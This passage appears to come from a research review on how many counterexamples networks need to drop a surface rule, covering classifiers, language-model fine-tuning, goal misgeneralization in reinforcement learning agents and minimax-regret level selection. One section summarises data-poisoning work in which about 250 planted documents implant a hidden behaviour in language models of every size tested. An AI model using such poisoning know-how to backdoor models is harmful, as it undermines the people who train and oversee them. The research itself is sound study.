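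Rare counterexamples were much less of a problem for pretrained networks. In image tasks, the counterexample rate had little effect on the performance of networks pretrained on a large image collection. Networks that started from random weights failed to learn the intended feature in the bird photographs. The formula describes how long a network takes to build a feature, so it probably has little bearing on a network that already has the feature and only needs to start using it. This may be why ten sentences were enough for RoBERTa-base.

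### Repeating the same counterexamples

A developer with few counterexamples can train for longer, but the network then sees the same ones repeatedly and may memorize them as exceptions. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks on fixed sets of 20,000 to 60,000 strings. Many of the networks trained on product features never learned the intended rule well, unlike those with an unlimited supply of new strings, and the result depended heavily on the initial weights.

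Repeating examples can also fail because they make up too small a share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography contained five facts about a person, such as their birth city and employer. With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, training 16 times as long barely helped, although the model had by then seen each biography about 3,000 times.

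When the share was above 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose linearly with 1/share, as one would expect if the model needed a fixed number of repetitions. At lower shares, training time rose much faster. At 25%, it was more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. A model that cannot store everything reduces its average loss most by storing the facts that appear often, so it leaves out facts below a certain frequency. Larger models had lower thresholds. Training on a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, also helped models memorize more of them.

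Learning a rule from counterexamples should take less capacity than memorizing 1.6 million separate facts, so these thresholds probably do not apply directly to counterexamples. But Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when they taught models a single skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. Neither task had a surface rule competing with the intended one, so the share can matter even without such competition, at least in small models.

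### Changing the share without adding counterexamples

The CelebA experiment of Sagawa and colleagues provides some evidence about the effect of share alone. Their large model did much better on its worst group after they discarded most of the photographs to make the groups equal in size. Discarding photographs cannot add counterexamples, so the improvement must have come from the change in proportions. Giving rare groups more weight did not have this effect, although it also raises their share of the loss.

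This result may not apply to a mixed-rate experiment with clean labels. In Sagawa and colleagues' account, the share matters because a noisy intended feature leaves more examples to memorize as the dataset grows. If the intended rule fits every example, it leaves none to memorize, and the comparison between the two rules depends only on the number of counterexamples. So the share may matter more when the intended feature is noisy, as it often is in real data.

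### How a few examples can plant a new association

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied how few examples can teach a network a new surface rule. They used three image datasets, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images, and added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in one corner or faint noise over the whole image, to a few images from one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

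With the strongest noise pattern, the effect was significant after one to three training examples in all three datasets and for both classes tested in each. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had a larger effect than small ones in a corner. Changing many of the networks' answers took more examples. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further at about 10 to 100 examples, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

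Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with natural backgrounds. They removed every training photograph with a particular background, such as an autumn scene, and then put back a few that all showed the same type of object. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs were enough to make a pretrained network misclassify significantly more objects with that background as that type.

These experiments do not separate number from share either, because the datasets were all about the same size. Yang and colleagues also analyzed a simple linear model. If the pattern stands out clearly from the noise, the effect in that model jumps as soon as the share rises above zero. Stronger weight decay reduced the effect in their networks. It might also make a network respond less to a few useful counterexamples, but they did not test this.

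The clearest evidence that the number matters comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to implant a simple hidden behavior in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of their data.

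Anthropic reported that 100 planted documents did not reliably implant the behavior in any of the models. For the two smaller sizes, halving or doubling the ordinary data barely changed the number of planted documents needed. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. It is still unclear whether the same holds for larger models or more complex behaviors.

### Is planting an association a fair guide to replacing a rule?

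These results count against the idea that networks ignore anything with a negligible effect on average error. The models learned from a 0.00016% share, which would be below almost any plausible tolerance. Networks should also be able to learn from a very small share of counterexamples, provided the information in them is easy to extract.

However, the training data usually contains no examples that contradict a planted association. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, every training image with the added pattern belonged to the same class. By contrast, in the title-case task at the 0.1% rate, all but five of the roughly 5,000 title-case sentences support the surface rule. Adding more ordinary data to a poisoning experiment brings few or no new examples of the planted pattern, while adding more ambiguous data to a mixed-rate experiment brings many new examples that fit the surface rule.

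Dasgupta and colleagues' film-review experiment suggests that this competition matters. Their networks did much better when they had never seen the word "film" than when they had seen it in reviews of only one sentiment, even with counterexamples in the data. The existing association was evidently harder to overcome than a lack of experience with the word.

The planted patterns were also easy to detect, while the intended feature in a mixed-rate experiment may be hard to extract, so in this respect the planted association is more like a surface rule than an intended one. If ten counterexamples share an accidental property, such as a phrase from their template, the poisoning results suggest that a network could learn to rely on that property. The number of examples needed to plant an association is therefore probably closer to a lower limit on the number needed to replace a favored rule than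 to an estimate of it.

### An experiment that would separate number from share

No mixed-rate study of language models appears to have varied the number of counterexamples and the size of the training set independently. The simplest version needs four combinations. This table gives the counterexample rate for each:

| | 10,000 training examples | 1 million training examples |
|---|---|---|
| **10 counterexamples** | 0.1% | 0.001% |
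| **1,000 counterexamples** | 10% | 0.1% |

Suppose a network switches with 10 counterexamples among 10,000 examples. If only the number matters, it should also switch with 10 among a million. If only the share matters, it should fail there but switch with 1,000 among a million. A larger grid would show whether the answer lies in between. If *N* is the size of the training set and *k* is the smallest number of counterexamples that makes the network switch, the experimenter could fit this curve:

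*k* = *A* × *N*^α

An α of 0 means that only the number matters, and an α of 1 means that only the share does. With an α of 0.5, a training set 100 times as large would need 10 times as many counterexamples.

The result would depend on how long the networks train. With the MSGS settings of five passes in batches of 16, a network trains for 3,125 steps on 10,000 examples. If ten of those are counterexamples, it processes each one five times, for a total of 50 presentations. With ten counterexamples in a million examples, five passes take 312,500 steps but still include 50 presentations of counterexamples. If the experimenter kept the number of steps at 3,125 instead, the network would get through only 5% of the million examples, which would include half a counterexample on average and often none. The experiment therefore needs one version with a fixed number of passes and one with a fixed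 number of steps.

Answering this question also requires comparing repeated counterexamples with new ones. A network shown 10 counterexamples 100 times each gets as many presentations as one shown 1,000 different counterexamples once. If the 1,000 different ones work much better, variety matters as well as number. The added ambiguous examples should also be new, because copies would add no variety to the evidence for the surface rule.

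Finally, the experimenter should run the grid on rule pairs that differ in extractability, using both pretrained and untrained networks. If the gradient formula is a good guide, an untrained network learning an intended feature that is hard to extract should depend strongly on the share when the number of steps is fixed, while a pretrained network that can already extract the feature should depend on it less.

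## How many disambiguating episodes does a reinforcement learning agent need?

In reinforcement learning, a proxy objective may earn the same reward as the intended one throughout training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the proxy. It differs from a failure of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about.

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a counterexample is a distinguishing level, where pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended objective. In four small games, agents with standard training learned the intended objective when such levels made up about 1% to 10% of training. That was thousands of levels in some games and more than a hundred thousand in others. The agents all started from random weights, so they are more comparable to the untrained networks in earlier sections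 than to RoBERTa.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In ordinary levels the coin is at the far right, so "move right" earns as much as "get the coin". When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, agents trained only on ordinary levels generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

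They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0 to 20%, and tested them on new levels where the coin was always placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

Langosco and colleagues give the failure rates only as a graph. An early version of the graph appears in jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, where a commenter, adamShimi, read it as showing that 2% of random coins cut goal misgeneralization to a third. If so, at most a third of test episodes still ended in misgeneralization, which would put the switch point at or below 2%. The first version of the paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists doses of 0, 1%, 2%, 5%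 and 10%, so 1% is the only dose between zero and 2%.

The graph also includes a baseline for accidental success. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins misgeneralized slightly less often than this baseline implies, which suggests that the coin still had some influence on them.

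The researchers counted deaths and stuck agents separately from goal misgeneralization. The separation matters because the two kinds of failure may move in opposite directions. In the 2021 graph, adamShimi noticed that failures of skill increased as randomly placed coins became more common. He suggested that some agents had learned that moving right was not enough before they could do anything better.

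### Cheese near the corner

In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and these agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, which they enlarged from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

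The share of distinguishing levels cannot explain this result. If the region is a square of 5 by 5 cells and the cheese is equally likely to be in any of them, it is outside the exact corner in 96% of the training levels. Those levels are evidence against "go to the corner", but they are all consistent with "go to the upper right and look for cheese there". This second rule is conditional, like those in the question-formation experiments, and only cheese in other parts of the maze can rule it out.

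### Three mazes with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the effect of much smaller doses. They built three games on a 13-by-13 grid, based on those of Langosco and colleagues:

| Game | Intended objective | Proxy objective | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
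| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed independently |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, collecting every key works fairly well as a proxy when keys are scarce, because every key can open a chest. With ten keys and three chests, the agent wastes time collecting seven keys it cannot use.

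The standard training method was domain randomization, in which each update uses a fresh batch of levels from a fixed mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the mixture from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

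In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, they pursued the intended objective once the share reached about 1%. Below these thresholds, agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy objective. Their low scores on the intended objective were therefore mostly due to pursuing the wrong goal rather than a lack of skill.

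Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. As the share of distinguishing levels increased, agents reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed at certain positions. An agent with a middling average score may therefore be reliable in one part of the maze and fail in another.

### How little a proxy can cost in training

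Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the failures with a theorem about agents that only approximately maximize their reward. It uses these quantities, with total reward in a level scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β is their share in deployment.
- *C* is a minimum loss: in each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than *C*.
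- ε is the tolerance, meaning how far an agent's average reward may fall short of the best possible average.

Theorem 1 applies when α ≤ ε. In that case, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, even though:

- in training, its average reward is within ε of the best possible
- in deployment, its average reward is more than β*C* below the best possible

The proof constructs such a policy, which loses nothing on ordinary levels because the proxy leads to optimal behavior there. On distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole range of rewards. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.

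Here is an invented example. The best policy earns 0.9 in every level, while a policy that pursues the proxy earns 0.9 in ordinary levels and 0.1 in distinguishing ones:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Best average | Average when pursuing the proxy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.8992 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.008 |
| 2.5% | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
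| 100% (deployment) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, the proxy-pursuing policy counts as near-optimal if distinguishing levels make up at most 2.5% of training, but it loses almost all of its reward in deployment.

This applies the tolerance argument from the previous section to rewards. Theorem 1 establishes that a near-optimal policy can misgeneralize, but it leaves out inductive bias, so it doesn't establish whether training will find that policy or another near-optimal one.

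The experiments suggest that inductive bias matters a good deal. The two cheese games used the same training method, network design and number of steps, and in both an agent that misses the cheese loses nearly all its reward. The threshold was still about ten times as high in Cheese in the Corner as in the other game, though it should have been similar in both if tolerance alone set it.

### From shares to numbers of levels

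The training settings make it possible to calculate how many distinguishing levels the agents saw. In each training cycle, the agent played 256 levels for 128 steps each, or 32,768 steps in total. A run of 200 million steps therefore covered about 1.56 million levels, and a run of 400 million steps covered twice as many. These are the expected numbers of distinguishing levels under standard training:

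| Share | Cheese games | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 156 | 313 |
| 0.1% | 1,563 | 3,125 |
| 1% | 15,625 | 31,250 |
| 10% | 156,250 | 312,500 |

The true numbers are slightly lower because some of the levels generated to distinguish the objectives fail to do so. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, walls made the cheese unreachable in about 7% of these levels.

In Cheese in the Corner, agents still pursued the proxy after more than 15,000 distinguishing levels, whereas ten counterexamples were enough for RoBERTa-base. Besides the lack of pretraining, one likely reason is that a reward carries less information than a label. A labeled counterexample gives the network the right answer, while an agent that goes to an empty corner learns only that going there earned no reward, and must find the cheese by chance to learn what does.

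The numbers for CoinRun are less certain. Koch and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so a 2% rate implies about 2,000 different levels with a random coin, which the agents played repeatedly. In the original version of the game, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. If the same limit applied here, the agents played at least 200,000 episodes, of which at least 4,000 had a random coin. Both numbers were probably several times higher, since a successful agent finishes well before the limit.

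Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents for longer on Cheese on a Dish, with three seeds per setting. Converting their shares into numbers gives a clearer view of the results for standard training:

| Share | Training steps | Distinguishing levels seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 15,625 | Pursues the intended objective |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,563 | Misgeneralizes |
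| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 11,719 | Gradually stops misgeneralizing |
| 0.01% | 1,500 million | 1,172 | Improves little |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the gains from longer training as slight, with diminishing returns at the lower shares. But at 0.01%, even the longest run included fewer distinguishing levels than the short run at 0.1%, which also failed. All four results are consistent with the agent needing somewhere between about 1,600 and 12,000 distinguishing levels in this game, whatever their share. This matches Qiu and colleagues' formula for rare counterexamples. Testing this properly would take a longer run at 0.01%, which would need about 15 billion steps to reach 12,000 distinguishing levels.

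### Why 2% was enough in one game and 10% was needed in another

No experiment has isolated the reason for the difference between CoinRun and Cheese in the Corner, but the studies point to several possible causes.

The best-tested factor is how prominent the proxy is in what the agent observes. In the grid games, the agent sees a stack of 15-by-15 grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. For Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the cheese in one grid but the dish in six identical grids, to encourage agents to pursue the dish. When they used only one grid for the dish, even standard training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. Adding more copies made it much more likely to fail. The copies contain no new information, so the 1% threshold depends on how prominent the dish is as well as on how often it misleads the agent. Hermann and colleagues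 saw the same effect in image classifiers when they amplified features.

Another possible cause is that the agent sometimes has to learn a new skill from the distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary levels already train the mouse to reach an object anywhere in the maze, so it only has to switch from following the dish to following the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary levels only train it to reach one fixed place, so it must learn nearly everything about reaching the cheese elsewhere from the distinguishing levels. CoinRun probably falls in between, because an agent that already runs and jumps through the level may need only a small change of course to collect the coin.

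The share of levels can also differ from the share of training time. A CoinRun episode ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin or when time runs out. An agent that runs past the coin and survives can therefore spend hundreds of steps at the far wall. Suppose that a successful episode takes 100 steps and a missed coin leads to the full 1,000. If 2% of episodes have a coin that the agent misses, they take up about 17% of its training steps:

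(0.02 × 1,000) / (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 100) = 0.17

In the grid games, the agent always spends 128 steps on each level, so 2% of levels is also 2% of steps. Part of the gap between 2% and 10% may come from this difference in how the studies allocate training time, but neither study measured its effect, and many of the extra steps at the wall may teach the agent very little.

The training settings also differed. Koch and colleagues list a learning rate ten times that of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and their bonus for varied actions was ten times as large as in the two cheese games. The larger bonus might have helped agents find a misplaced coin by chance. The two doses also reflect slightly different criteria, since 2% is where misgeneralization in CoinRun fell sharply, while 10% is roughly where agents in two of the grid games began to generalize correctly.

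Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's training history affects what it pursues. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, in either one or two stages, then observed which of two objects each chose in new mazes. They did not vary the number of disambiguating episodes. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. Langosco and colleagues, using other objects, had found that color mattered more. Their agents, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So there may be no general answer to whether shape or color is the easier feature for an agent, and the number of disambiguating episodes needed with one pair of objects may not hold for another.

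Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent learned to value the new feature of the second goal much less than it otherwise would have. This suggests that distinguishing levels might work less well if a developer adds them only after the agent has learned a proxy. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. didn't test this when they varied the share of distinguishing levels, because they mixed those levels in from the start.

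### Selecting levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main proposal is to change which levels the agent trains on. Their criterion is regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent expects to earn there:

regret = best possible reward − the agent's expected reward

In the cheese games, a reward loses 0.1% of its value with each step of delay. If the cheese is ten steps away, the best possible reward is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99. An agent that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.99. If the cheese is in the corner, the same agent takes the shortest path to it and has no regret. High regret therefore identifies distinguishing levels without anyone specifying the proxy in advance.

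In minimax regret training, a procedure called the adversary searches for the mixture of levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize this worst-case regret. By Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward in deployment is at most ε below the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets.

The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. In the invented example above, the proxy-pursuing policy loses only 0.008 when 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An adversary that chose only distinguishing levels would raise the loss to 0.8, far above a tolerance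 of 0.02. The original share of distinguishing levels, α, does not appear in the result.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The levels the adversary can choose must include the situations that matter in deployment.
- The reward must be correct in those levels.
- The adversary must find the mixture with the highest regret. If it comes close but does not succeed, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
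- If the agent cannot see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and this can weaken the guarantee too.

Choosing the levels where the agent gets the least reward does not work, because some levels are impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, levels with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. An impossible level has no regret, since no policy could do better there.

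Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions of the adversary, each of which keeps a collection of 4,096 levels:

1. Prioritized level replay generates new levels from the original mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each one and keeps those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on levels from this collection.
2. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels used for training. In the main experiments, it could move walls and the mouse's starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

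They combined each with two ways of estimating regret. The exact method calculates the best possible reward by searching for the best route, which is practical only in simple games. The sampled method substitutes the highest reward that the agent has ever earned in that level. This table compares the shares of distinguishing levels at which agents learned the intended objective:

| Game | Standard training | Selection with sampled regret | ACCEL with exact regret |
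|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | 1% or less | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Less than 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL did worse than standard training | 0.001% |

The lowest nonzero share tested was 0.001%, so ACCEL with exact regret may work at even lower shares. In the two games where standard training needed about 10%, it reduced the required share by a factor of about 10,000.

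The table gives shares of the mixture from which the adversary draws, not of the levels on which the agent trains. Both methods make distinguishing levels more common in training, so the agent trains on a much larger share of them than the table suggests. Even so, very few original levels are involved. ACCEL generated one batch of new levels for each batch used in training. If both had 256 levels, a run in the cheese games would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels at a share of 0.001%. In Cheese in the Corner, the edits never moved the cheese, so the agent would have trained with it in at most about 16 places outside the corner. The agent evidently learned something general enough to reach the cheese in other places.

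Selection takes more computation because the agent has to play extra levels so that the adversary can estimate its regret. This increased the training time for the cheese games from about 40 minutes to about 80. Standard training for twice as long would have doubled the number of distinguishing levels, a much smaller increase than selection achieved.

Selection can't help if the adversary never encounters a distinguishing level. When the mixture contained none, the main versions of both methods failed. Another version of ACCEL succeeded even then because it could also move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, which let it create its own distinguishing levels. This approach requires an editing procedure that can make the relevant change.

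Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used Cheese in the Corner to test how different the distinguishing levels need to be. They placed the cheese in these levels only within a small region around the corner, as Langosco and colleagues had done, and then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents with standard training did badly for every region size. Selecting levels by regret increased the share of distinguishing levels in training and in some cases led to correct behavior wherever the cheese was, so more training on nearby exceptions can sometimes make up for a lack of distant ones.

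The failure in Keys and Chests came from poor estimates of regret. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. Its true regret is about two chests. The sampled estimate is zero, because it compares the agent's usual result with the agent's best result, and both are one chest. The adversary then discards the kind of level the agent needs. In the cheese games, an agent may stumble on the cheese once, which reveals that a high reward was possible. An agent is much less likely to open several scarce chests quickly by chance.

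These errors affected ACCEL more than prioritized level replay, probably because ACCEL also fills its collection with copies of the wrong levels. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games, so its advantage in Keys and Chests depended on knowing how well a perfect agent would have done.

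## Can choosing or using counterexamples better lower the number?

Selecting levels by regret can greatly reduce the share of distinguishing levels that a reinforcement learning agent needs. Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of counterexamples that classifiers need. Some of their methods find counterexamples in unlabeled data or give more weight to those already in the training set. Others use counterexamples to retrain only the last layer of a network, or to choose between several rules the network has already learned. The best of these methods need fewer than 20 labels, but the published numbers often leave out other counterexamples the methods use, such as unlabeled ones. Two newer methods for language models, inoculation prompting and inoculation midtraining, add no counterexamples.

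Most of the classifier experiments use the photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The standard training set has 4,795 photographs, and in 240 of them (5%) the background does not match the bird. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network gets wrong most often. A network that relies entirely on the background scores close to 0.

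### Finding counterexamples in unlabeled data

In active learning, a developer trains a network on a few labeled examples, finds the unlabeled examples on which it is least confident, has a person label them, and trains again. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether this finds counterexamples. They ranked each unlabeled example *x* by this score, where p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the network gives to label *y*:

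a(*x*) = −max p(*y* | *x*), taken over all labels *y*

The procedure selects a photograph that the network classifies with 51% confidence (a score of −0.51) before one it classifies with 95% confidence (−0.95). A photograph of a bird on the wrong background is likely to rank high, because the bird and the background point to different labels.

Tamkin and colleagues started with 40 labeled bird photographs and added 320 more, five at a time. Compared with random selection, active learning raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points, and by 25 points on birds with the wrong background. Random selection needed five times as many labels as active learning to reach the same final accuracy. On other datasets the ratio was smaller, at 1.8 for identifying animals in wildlife photographs, 1.6 for detecting people in scenes with trees or buildings, and 1.3 for predicting the star ratings of product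 reviews.

Needing fewer labels does not necessarily mean needing fewer counterexamples. If all 360 bird photographs were selected at random, about 18 would be counterexamples. With a fifth as many labels, or 72, the network would still see 18 counterexamples if they made up a quarter of the labeled photographs. Active learning did select counterexamples at a much higher rate than their share of the pool. Much of the gain may therefore come from that higher rate, with each counterexample having about the same effect as before.

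This would also explain why the gain grew as Tamkin and colleagues made counterexamples rarer in the pool. The gain is smaller when the difficulty does not come from rare counterexamples. *Plex* (2022) tested active learning with large pretrained models on standard image classification and found savings of about 20% to 30%.

Active learning does not require the developer to know the surface rule, but the network must already represent both features. Without pretraining, active learning did not help or made the results worse. On the bird photographs, the procedure used with an untrained network selected images with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making the features easier to separate, but their evidence is modest. A linear classifier identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time from a pretrained network's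 representations and 31% of the time from an untrained network's, compared with 25% for guessing.

The method did not help even pretrained networks on tumor images and satellite photographs, which differ a good deal from the pretraining images. It also needs reliable labels and a pool that contains counterexamples.

### Giving counterexamples more weight

A developer who already has counterexamples can make them count for more in training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, in which each group of examples, such as the counterexamples, counts according to its share of the data. If L*g* is the network's mean loss on group *g*, group-robust training instead aims to minimize the worst-group loss:

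L_worst = max L*g*, taken over all groups

A simpler method keeps the average but replaces the shares with weights that the developer chooses. In this invented example, there are 10,000 training examples, and 100 of them (1%) are counterexamples. The developer gives the counterexamples half of the total weight:

| Network | Loss on ambiguous examples | Loss on counterexamples | Average loss | Loss with equal weights | Worst-group loss |
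|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the surface rule | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.129 | 1.55 | 3.0 |
| Has partly learned the intended rule | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favors the surface rule, because 0.129 is less than 0.3. The other two measures favor the intended rule. When the two groups have equal total weight, each counterexample counts 99 times as much as an ambiguous example. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, raising the effective rate from 1% to 50% would increase the remaining gradient toward the intended feature from 4% to 100%.

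However, the extra weight adds no information, because there are still only 100 different counterexamples. One labeling mistake among them does as much damage as 99 mistakes among the ambiguous examples. If individual losses vary equally in both groups, the weighted average loss is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 396 examples.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, collected results for several methods of this kind. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) increases the weight of the worst group as training proceeds, so it needs a group label for every training example. To provide these labels, a developer must know what the surface feature is. Just Train Twice avoids this by training one network to find the difficult examples and then giving them more weight in a second network. Subsampling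 discards examples until all the groups are the same size. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Birds | Blond hair (CelebA) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

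In the sentence-pair task, the surface feature is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions.

On the bird photographs, Group DRO gained 16.5 points over standard training without any new training examples, so it shifts the dose-response curve. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that all these methods use a separate validation set to choose their settings. A count of training counterexamples leaves out the many group-labeled counterexamples in this set. Even Just Train Twice, which uses no group labels in training, needs them for validation.

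Training settings probably matter a good deal. Sagawa and colleagues found that giving counterexamples extra weight did not help large models that fitted all their training data, so weighting may work only when the settings stop a network from memorizing the counterexamples.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers extract. If these include the intended feature, the network may follow the surface rule only because the last layer gives the surface feature too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on bird photographs without counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on photographs with land or water backgrounds, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. A network trained only on birds with gray backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognize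 the birds almost as well.

Their method has two steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Keep all the layers except the last one fixed, and train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group.

For the bird photographs, the second step used about 500 held-out images, about 250 of them counterexamples. It raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is usually a helpful clue.

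This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the held-out images roughly doubled the number of counterexamples. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues comes closer to comparing two uses of the same counterexamples. They removed all 240 from the original training data and used them only to retrain the last layer, averaging the results from ten balanced samples of 224 images. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 74.9% when standard training included the counterexamples from the start. Most of the gain therefore comes from which part of the network the counterexamples affect.

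It can also help if the counterexamples are new to the network. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 89.0% when the network trained on the counterexamples only in the second step, but 80.7% when it trained on them in both. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that after the first step, the network represents counterexamples it has trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to those works less well on new ones.

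They also varied the counterexample rate for a small network that had no pretraining. It had to classify handwritten digits, with color as the surface feature:

| Counterexample rate in standard training | Worst-group accuracy after standard training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 77.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 85.1% | 93.8% |

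The middle column shows an ordinary dose-response curve. It is zero at the two lowest rates, although the last column shows that the network had learned a good deal about the digits' shapes by then. But the images for the second step had random colors, so most of them, probably thousands, were counterexamples. The last column therefore does not show that a network can learn the intended rule from so few counterexamples in total.

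Retraining the last layer fails when earlier layers have not learned the intended feature. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs reached only 53.9%. In another task, each image combined a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, the network's representations contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to classify it well. When 1% of the training images were counterexamples, the representations contained almost as much information about the vehicle as those of a network trained on vehicles alone. The first step may therefore need a few counterexamples if the intended feature is hard to learn.

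Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the networks remained susceptible to surface features. The developer must also know what the surface feature is to be able to balance the groups. The published successes are for image classifiers and BERT, which are small by the standards of 2026.

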